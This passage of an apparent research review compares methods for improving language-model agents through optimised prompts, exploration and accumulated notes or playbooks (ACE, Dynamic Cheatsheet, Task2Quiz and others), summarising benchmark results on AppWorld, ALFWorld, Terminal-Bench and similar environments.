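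Having no test at all was worse. In one run, the program accepted every revision. Success peaked at 70.0%, but the mutator kept editing the prompt, and by the end success had fallen to 8.3%. The final prompt contains contradictory instructions in nearby sentences, one to drop an object only when directly facing the target and the other to turn away from the target before dropping it.

On average over the five tasks, the best optimised prompts raised success from 65.5% to 79.2%, and 94% of that gain came from PutNext. The other four tasks gained about one percentage point each. The detailed prompt already contained most of what the agent needed for those tasks, so the optimiser had less to add.

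### Finishing a task without learning the surroundings

ReAPO's ablation suggested that optimisers need detailed results on some unfamiliar tasks, but the traces contain only what the agent came across. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an environment agents come across. Their method, Task2Quiz, gives an agent a set of tasks in a text adventure, then asks it questions about the game's world.

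The researchers generated 30 games with 3 to 20 rooms each. They chose tasks that together would take a successful agent to every reachable room and object. They also locked some doors and containers and added useless keys. The quiz's 1,967 questions cover where objects are, how the rooms connect, which direction one room lies from another, which key fits a lock, and whether a box is locked.

GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of the tasks and answered 50.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed only 34.4% of the tasks but answered 58.6% of the questions correctly. Task success is therefore a poor measure of what an agent has learned about its surroundings.

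Qwen's lead on the quiz doesn't show that it knew more about the games than GPT-5.1. If an agent had no chance to find something out, because it never entered the room or tried the box, the quiz counts the question as one that the agent can't answer. Agents that fail more tasks see less, so more of their questions are of this kind, and they can score well on them by admitting that they don't know. This might explain part of Qwen's lead.

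GPT-5.1 scored highest on where objects were (62.5%) and lowest on properties such as whether something was locked (35.9%), which an agent often discovers only by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is too little exploration. Their data fit this, but a wrong answer could also mean that the agent had seen the evidence and forgotten it, or that it guessed when it should have said it didn't know.

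They also replaced the full record of earlier tasks with each of three memory systems, which store selected or summarised information. Every model did better on the tasks with the full record. GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, completed 61.2% of the tasks with the full record and between 39.3% and 51.3% with the memory systems. On the quiz, the differences were smaller, and one memory system slightly beat the full record with two of the three models. The losses on the tasks resemble Lee and colleagues' finding that written summaries could not replace full traces for optimisers.

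### Finding a fact and ignoring it

An agent may come across useful information and still not act on it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it.

The researchers used three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, and in SWE-Bench Verified they fix bugs in real software. For both, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they added a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" and listed it in the help text. They counted a solution as found if it appeared in anything the agent read, and as used if the agent opened the file, ran it or issued the command.

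| Benchmark | Runs that found the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79% to 81% | 37% to 50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53% to 98% | 6% to 17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6% |

The ranges cover the models gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A that the researchers had trained on tasks like Terminal-Bench's. In AppWorld, the help text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, and the model used the command in 0.5%.

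The agents' reasoning gave little sign that they ignored solutions because they suspected a trap or felt that using them would be cheating. The researchers had GLM-4.7 read the agents' reasoning just after they had seen a solution and not used it. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and few in which an agent said it preferred its own approach (at most 4.9% on any benchmark). In most cases on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. An agent's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its choices, so this doesn't completely rule out a learned reluctance to use ready-made answers. But the file's name made little difference on Terminal-Bench, where agents opened the file in about 37% of runs whether it was called solution.sh or README.md.

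Changing what the agent could do, or how much it thought, had a larger effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 11% of runs with little reasoning and in 37% with a lot. On SWE-Bench, giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them complete more tasks but use the planted solution less often. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a familiar tool go straight to editing without first looking around.

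The prompt also affected how often gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution. On Terminal-Bench, it did so in 23% of runs with the basic prompt and in 37% with a prompt that told it to explore first and investigate every file it found. The same instruction raised its score on the ordinary benchmark, which has no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%. A general instruction like this can help an agent pick up local facts on its own, and an optimiser could write it without knowing anything about the environment.

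Information in the prompt still had a much larger effect than the same information in a folder. The table gives gpt-oss-120b's success on Terminal-Bench.

| Where the solution was | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 44.5% |
| In the working folder | 55.9% |
| In the folder, with a reminder to reflect when the agent first saw it | 60.0% |
| In the task prompt | 76.3% |
| In the folder, with an instruction in the prompt to run it | 81.7% |

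Putting the solution in the prompt added about 32 points, almost three times as much as leaving it in the folder, which is a good reason to put environment knowledge in a prompt even when the agent could look it up. A calendar assistant might read in the booking tool's documentation that "ok" doesn't confirm a booking, and still treat it as confirmation. The comparison is limited because a full solution is far more useful than a single fact about a tool, and none of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026.

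### Exploring before acting

In the tests by Engländer and colleagues, agents came across the solution by accident while working on a task. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, instead told agents only to explore. Each agent had up to 100 steps in ALFWorld, in ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple experiments, or in TextCraft, where they combine materials according to hidden recipes. The researchers listed what a good explorer should discover in each environment, such as rooms, objects and ways to use them, and measured the share each agent found.

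The researchers then added a written summary of the agent's findings to the prompt of another model, always the small Qwen3-4B, and compared its success at tasks with and without the summary. The figures are averages over the three environments.

| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
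| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Summaries from poor explorers made the other model slightly worse, and only summaries from the two strongest explorers helped. The quality of a summary may depend on more than coverage, since Claude Opus 4.5 presumably also writes clearer notes than a model with seven billion parameters. Adding environment knowledge doesn't always improve a prompt, because incomplete notes take up space and can mislead the model.

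Training a model to complete tasks made it explore less. Qwen2.5-7B used 37 to 63 of its 100 steps before training, depending on the environment, and 7 to 12 afterwards. A reward for finishing tasks doesn't encourage a model to look at anything the task doesn't require.

Ye and colleagues therefore trained the small models with two rewards, using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA. One reward was for completing a task and the other was for the share of the environment discovered, with five training runs using the first for every one using the second. The table gives average success over the three environments, with and without a chance to explore before the task.

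| Model | Training | No exploration first | Exploration first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on tasks. Adding training on exploration raised success by about three points when the model went straight to the task, and by about two more when it explored first. Only the models with both kinds of training combined high success with a benefit from exploring. They also got stuck less often. In failed runs, the model trained only on tasks repeated actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error, while the model with both kinds of training repeated actions 24.9% of the time and recovered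 from errors 20.1% of the time.

The researchers then changed ALFWorld by moving objects, altering what the agent had to do before using them, and adding distracting items. The model trained only on tasks performed much worse. The model trained on both tasks and exploration, when given a chance to explore first, had the smallest drop in performance and the highest success rate. An optimised prompt also goes out of date when its environment changes, whereas an agent that explored first could learn how a new booking tool behaves.

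Engländer and colleagues also tried to train agents to use what they find by giving them examples to imitate, but none of their three attempts worked. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Ye and colleagues' result. Ye and colleagues rewarded agents for finding things, and their agents received the findings as a summary in the prompt, where Engländer and colleagues saw agents use information well.

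This training may matter less for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, discovered 89.5% of the items without it. Having a strong model explore carefully once, then giving its notes to a cheaper model, might achieve much of what training does.

### Running PromptAgent on an agent's task

None of these studies runs PromptAgent in an unfamiliar environment. Fernandes and colleagues come closest, with a search that proposes, tests and keeps prompts, but they compare it only with BALROG's agent.

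PromptAgent's reward would carry over easily to ALFWorld, since a program can count successful episodes just as it counts correct answers. Its error record would need to hold the whole sequence of commands and replies, since a failed episode has no correct answer to show. The record would then include the reply "Nothing happens" to the attempt to take a second statue, from which the optimiser could write the rule that the agent can carry only one object at a time, as AutoManual's Builder did.

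PromptAgent's tree search might help more here than it did on question answering. RAPOA keeps only one version of each prompt, and its eight searches from the detailed prompt ended with scores from 8.3% to 77.5% on PutNext. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that keeping several alternatives would reduce the risk of getting stuck early, and a tree search keeps several.

A typical PromptAgent search would take about 7,500 episodes. An episode of PutNext lasts about 60 steps and uses roughly 160,000 tokens between the descriptor and the actor, so the search would also need about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with about 200 million for RAPOA's 20 cycles.

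## Prompts that grow by entries: ACE and context collapse

AutoManual keeps its list of rules short, while ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) lets its list, called a playbook, grow much longer. Zhang and colleagues designed ACE in response to methods in which a model rewrites its whole prompt or memory at every step. Such a rewrite can erase everything the model has noted so far, which they call context collapse. Their example comes from a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet.

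### Rewriting the memory after every task

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) has a model keep notes while it works through a series of tasks. The model answers each question with its current notes in the prompt. In a separate call, the same model reads the question, its answer and the notes, and writes new notes to replace the old ones. It never learns whether the answer was correct, so it must judge for itself what is worth keeping. In a second version, the model also looks up the three most similar earlier questions and updates its notes before answering.

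Keeping notes works best when the same method solves many of the tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles with a plain prompt and 19% with the method's instructions but no notes. With notes it solved 99%, because it wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved it and kept reusing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12% to 14%. On 30 competition maths problems, Claude's score rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, but the instructions without notes had already raised it to 36.7%, so the notes added four correct answers. Notes sometimes lowered scores. On engineering questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 53.2% to 44.0%.

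Suzgun and colleagues had already noticed the weakness that ACE is meant to fix. Models are better at reading long texts than at writing them, and sometimes the model wrote a line such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying its old notes. Those notes were then lost, because the new text replaces the old. The researchers suggested a database that the model could consult without rewriting it.

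### One case of collapse

Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, where an agent does errands in simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Venmo by writing Python code that calls their functions. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The same agent with no notes scored 63.7%.

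The effect on accuracy is harder to judge than the loss of text. The 63.7% matches the agent's score on AppWorld's ordinary test set of 168 tasks. If all three figures come from that set, the agent completed 112 tasks with the long notes, 96 with the short ones and 107 with none. Losing the notes should have put it back near 107. Chance, or the other instructions in Dynamic Cheatsheet's prompt, may explain part of the further drop to 96.

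This is also a single case. The researchers describe collapse as a risk of any method in which a model rewrites its whole context, but on their full AppWorld test Dynamic Cheatsheet still beat the agent without notes by 9.5 points. GEPA and PromptAgent also rewrite whole prompts, but unlike Dynamic Cheatsheet they score each new version, so a prompt that had lost most of its useful content would probably score lower than an earlier one.

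### How ACE adds entries

ACE splits the work into three roles, all played by the same model in the main experiments:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt.
2. The Reflector reads the trace, along with the correct solution and the test results if they are available. It works out what went wrong and what to remember, and tags playbook entries as helpful, harmful or neutral. It can go over its analysis up to five times.
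3. The Curator compares these lessons with the playbook and writes new entries for whatever is missing.
4. A program numbers the new entries, adds them to the playbook and updates each entry's count of helpful and harmful tags.
5. The program removes near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means.

ACE does this one task at a time and goes through the training tasks up to five times. Because the model never writes out the whole playbook, it can't lose all of it in one step.

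Zhang and colleagues describe the last two steps as plain code with no language model involved, but their released code seems to work slightly differently. *Harness as a Language* (2026), a study of agent frameworks, reran ACE using a prompt from that code for merging near-duplicate entries with a language model. So some entries do get rewritten, but only where they overlap.

The Curator can add entries to the playbook but has no command to correct or delete one. This is why the playbook gets long, even though the Curator is instructed to be "concise and specific" and to prefer a focused playbook to an exhaustive one. It is also instructed to record what the apps' functions return when this is unclear, which is a direct request for environment knowledge.

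Entry shr-00009 in the AppWorld playbook covers payments involving people such as the user's roommates. Its instructions are to "always resolve identities from the correct source app", meaning the phone's contact list, to compare dates properly instead of matching text, and to check every condition before adding up the amounts. The advice about dates and conditions is general, but the advice about the contact list is environment knowledge, because another set of apps might store relationships somewhere else.

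ACE may not have discovered this fact by itself. The researchers put worked examples in the instructions for the Reflector and the Curator. In one, an agent guesses who the roommates are from payment descriptions instead of checking the phone's contacts. The Curator's example answer contains nearly the same sentence as the entry. Fernandes and colleagues similarly gave their optimiser a description of the game's physics. Some of ACE's gain on AppWorld may come from hints like these, which GEPA's optimiser may not have had.

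### Results on AppWorld and finance

Each AppWorld score below averages two measures over two test sets, one ordinary and one harder. The measures are the share of tasks completed and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant of the task. Some methods learn only from training tasks before the test, while others keep updating their notes after each answer during the test. All the results use DeepSeek-V3.1.

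| Method | When it learns | Sees correct answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | Never | No | 42.4 |
| Examples in the prompt | Before the test | Yes | 46.0 |
| GEPA | Before the test | Yes | 46.4 |
| ACE | Before the test | Yes | 59.4 |
| ACE | Before the test | No | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | No | 51.9 |
| ACE | During the test | No | 56.1 |
| ACE | Before and during | No | 59.5 |

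Withholding the correct answers lowered ACE's score by only 2.2 points, which is useful for a company that has traces but no answer key. AppWorld suits this kind of learning because bad code often produces an error message. A booking tool that returns "ok" after a failure would give the Reflector much less information.

Zhang and colleagues report that ACE beats Dynamic Cheatsheet by 7.6 points, but that version of ACE had learned before the test as well as during it. Without the earlier learning, ACE's lead is 4.2 points.

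They also tested two financial tasks. In FiNER, the model labels each item in company filings with one of 139 types, and in Formula it answers questions by calculating from financial figures.

| Method | When it learns | Sees correct answers | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Never | No | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA | Before the test | Yes | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE | Before the test | Yes | 78.3 | 85.5 |
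| ACE | Before the test | No | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | Yes | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | No | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE | During the test | Yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE | During the test | No | 67.3 | 78.5 |

When ACE learned during the test without access to the correct answers, it scored 3.4 points below the plain model on FiNER. A wrong label produces no error message, so the Reflector had only the opinion of the same model that had chosen the label. Entries based on mistaken opinions then went into the prompt for every later question. ACE kept most of its gain on Formula, perhaps because a model can find mistakes in a calculation by redoing it.

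The researchers also tested ACE on AppWorld with parts removed. With no Reflector and a single pass through the training tasks, it averaged 55.1. Adding the Reflector raised this to 56.8, and extra passes raised it to 59.4. The simplest version kept about three quarters of the full system's gain over the plain agent. None of these versions had a shorter playbook or stored it as one continuous text, so they don't test whether length or separate entries made the difference.

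ACE is quick and cheap to run. On AppWorld it needed 357 rollouts and 2.6 hours, while GEPA needed 1,434 rollouts and 15 hours. On FiNER, ACE cost $2.90 and took 1.5 hours when learning during the test, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, which writes out all its notes after every question, cost $17.70 and took 18 hours. Providers can also reduce the cost of running a long playbook by storing the processed form of text that many requests share.

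### Is it the detail that helps?

Zhang and colleagues infer that models, unlike people, do better with long and detailed contexts and can pick out what is relevant. Their comparison with GEPA can't establish this, because ACE also differs from GEPA in its roles, its repeated passes and how it stores text.

The GEPA prompt they print for AppWorld is also long and specific. It names the folder that holds the user's bills and the function that finds roommates, and it includes strategies for six kinds of errand. Some of its rules fit only one training task. One, for example, is to move files created in March to a folder for Rome and files created in April to one for Santorini. GEPA had found real facts about the environment, but it also used space on details that would never come up again. The difference between the two methods may lie in which details they kept.

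On ordinary question answering, shorter prompts can do at least as well. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts all the training errors into three to seven types before writing new prompts, and one of its four ways of writing a prompt forbids making it longer. Over seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target, its prompts averaged 74.7% with about 1,000 characters, while GEPA's averaged 70.9% with about 1,900. Every search started from a deliberately bad prompt, such as "Refuse to answer" for the privacy task, so the gap might be smaller from a sensible start. Zhang and colleagues would probably accept this result, since their claim is about agents and specialised fields, and they say that tasks like HotpotQA often need only concise instructions.

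In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the comparison for agents that the ACE paper lacks. They grew ACE playbooks with three open-weight models (two Qwen and one Gemma) on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They then cut each playbook to at most 40% of its tokens in several ways, so that prompts of about the same length held different entries. The scores are averages over eleven combinations of model, benchmark and type of feedback.

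| Entries in the prompt | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4 |
| Whole playbook | 51.2 |
| Random entries, up to 40% of tokens | 50.9 |
| Entries with the best tags, up to 40% | 50.9 |
| Entries chosen by experiment, up to 40% | 61.9 |

Deleting more than half of a playbook at random barely changed the average score, so the playbook's length did little good or harm. Choosing different entries at the same length made a difference of 11 points.

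The experiment in the last row is a randomised trial. A program sorts the entries into eight blocks by topic and gives each block a 50% chance of being included in each attempt at a practice task. It then compares the agent's success with and without each block and keeps the blocks that helped. The researchers test blocks because a single entry rarely changes success enough to measure. With $n$ attempts, the variance of a block's estimated effect is about $4\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of success on a task and can't exceed 0.25. The 684 attempts on AppWorld therefore give a standard error of up to 3.8 percentage points, so the method would usually miss a fact that only 2% of tasks need.

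On average, agents scored lower with the whole playbook than with none because some playbooks contained bad rules. The worst case was Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld when the Reflector saw only whether each task had passed or failed. The agent averaged 78.4 without a playbook and 19.2 with one. One rule in the playbook was to always give an answer when finishing a task, but many AppWorld tasks don't ask for one, and the checker marks an unnecessary answer as wrong. With such rules in the prompt, the agent gave answers on 69.0% of the tasks that didn't ask for one, compared with 37.5% without them. The Reflector had tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. When it could see the result of each test, it wrote no such rule.

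An ACE playbook can therefore be detailed, specific to its environment and wrong. GPT-5's instruction to return JSON in the insurance-claims task was a similar mistake. But ReAPO scored each new prompt, while ACE never compares success with and without an entry.

Luck also has a large effect. Pham and colleagues grew three playbooks from the same tasks in different orders, again with Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld but now with detailed test results. The playbooks scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 for no playbook. Using practice tasks to choose the best of three untrimmed playbooks, or no playbook, raised the average over the eleven combinations to 66.1. Adding the trimmed playbooks to the choice raised it only slightly, to 67.2. Testing a playbook before using it may therefore matter more than how its entries are written or trimmed.

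The same experiments offer little support for context collapse as a general problem. On the eight combinations where the researchers ran both methods, Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 61.3, ACE's whole playbooks about 51.6 and no notes 53.8. Most of the gap between Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE comes from that one AppWorld case where ACE did disastrously and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 83.1. Dynamic Cheatsheet also rewrote its notes only after every 16 or 32 tasks, so they had fewer chances to collapse than in the ACE paper.

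These results don't invalidate the original ones. Pham and colleagues were promoting their own method, used smaller models with extended reasoning switched off, and fed ACE its training tasks in batches instead of one at a time. ACE also did well in some of their tests, raising Gemma's success on ALFWorld from 50.6 to 84.3.

Results on stronger models were also mixed. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran ACE on 50 of AppWorld's harder tasks, in three different orders, without giving it the correct answers. GPT-5.4's score fell from 44.6 to 39.1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 41.8 to 43.2 and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 41.2 to 47.5. In the ACE paper, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 19.9 points on the harder set under similar conditions. ACE had less time to learn with only 50 tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

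Yan and colleagues also mixed AppWorld with five other benchmarks, including web research and software repair, and had ACE keep a single playbook for all of them. With separate playbooks, ACE beat the plain agent by an average of 2.3 points, but with the single playbook it scored 1.3 points lower than the plain agent. Methods that retrieve only the notes relevant to each task did better on the mixed stream than with separate notes. ACE always puts the whole playbook in the prompt, so it can't leave out facts about the other environments.

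### A shared store of notes at equal cost

Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, replace the single prompt for every task with a shared store of notes. Their agents start fresh each time, and only the notes change. After attempting a task, an agent posts observations to a forum for that task. These might include a function's signature, a wrong assumption about a file path or an approach that failed. Other agents reply with supporting or opposing evidence. In a second forum, agents discuss which lessons apply across tasks. A model then condenses the surviving claims into notes for each task and notes for all tasks, under headings such as confirmed constraints, rejected hypotheses and pitfalls.

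The researchers compared this system with GEPA and with OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves prompts and code. Each method had the same budget, about $76 for ARC-AGI-1 and $126 for Polyglot. ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and Polyglot is a set of coding exercises in six programming languages. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and each benchmark had 50 tasks.

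| Method | ARC-AGI-1 | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Shared notes | 86.7% | 68.0% |
| OpenEvolve | 54% | 46% |
| GEPA | 44% | 36% |

The figures for shared notes average three runs, and the others come from one run each. The lead is too large to be noise, but the methods were doing different jobs. The shared-notes system ran for ten generations, dropping each task once an agent solved it and sending new agents to the rest with notes from earlier attempts at those same tasks. Its score therefore counts every task that any agent solved in up to ten tries, while GEPA and OpenEvolve had to find one prompt that worked for all 50 tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, even if it learned nothing in between. The table doesn't separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the repeated tries.

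A second experiment removes this advantage. The researchers froze the notes after the tenth generation and gave agents a short memo drawn from them to use on 20 new tasks from each benchmark. They had picked tasks that both models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, failed in a trial run. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Model solving the tasks | No notes | Notes by Haiku 4.5 | Notes by GPT-5.4-mini |
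|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Polyglot | GPT-5.4-mini | 8.3% | 11.7% | 20.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Haiku 4.5 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 28.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.4-mini | 23.3% | 38.3% | 43.3% |

The notes helped in every combination, even when the other model had written them, though the gains ranged from less than one task to four out of 20. GEPA's and OpenEvolve's prompts were not tested on the same 20 tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether notes carry over better than an optimised prompt. The gains were larger on ARC-AGI-1, which has no unfamiliar tools or local rules to learn. The notes probably helped there by passing on advice about solving grid puzzles, such as which patterns to look for and how to check a guess.
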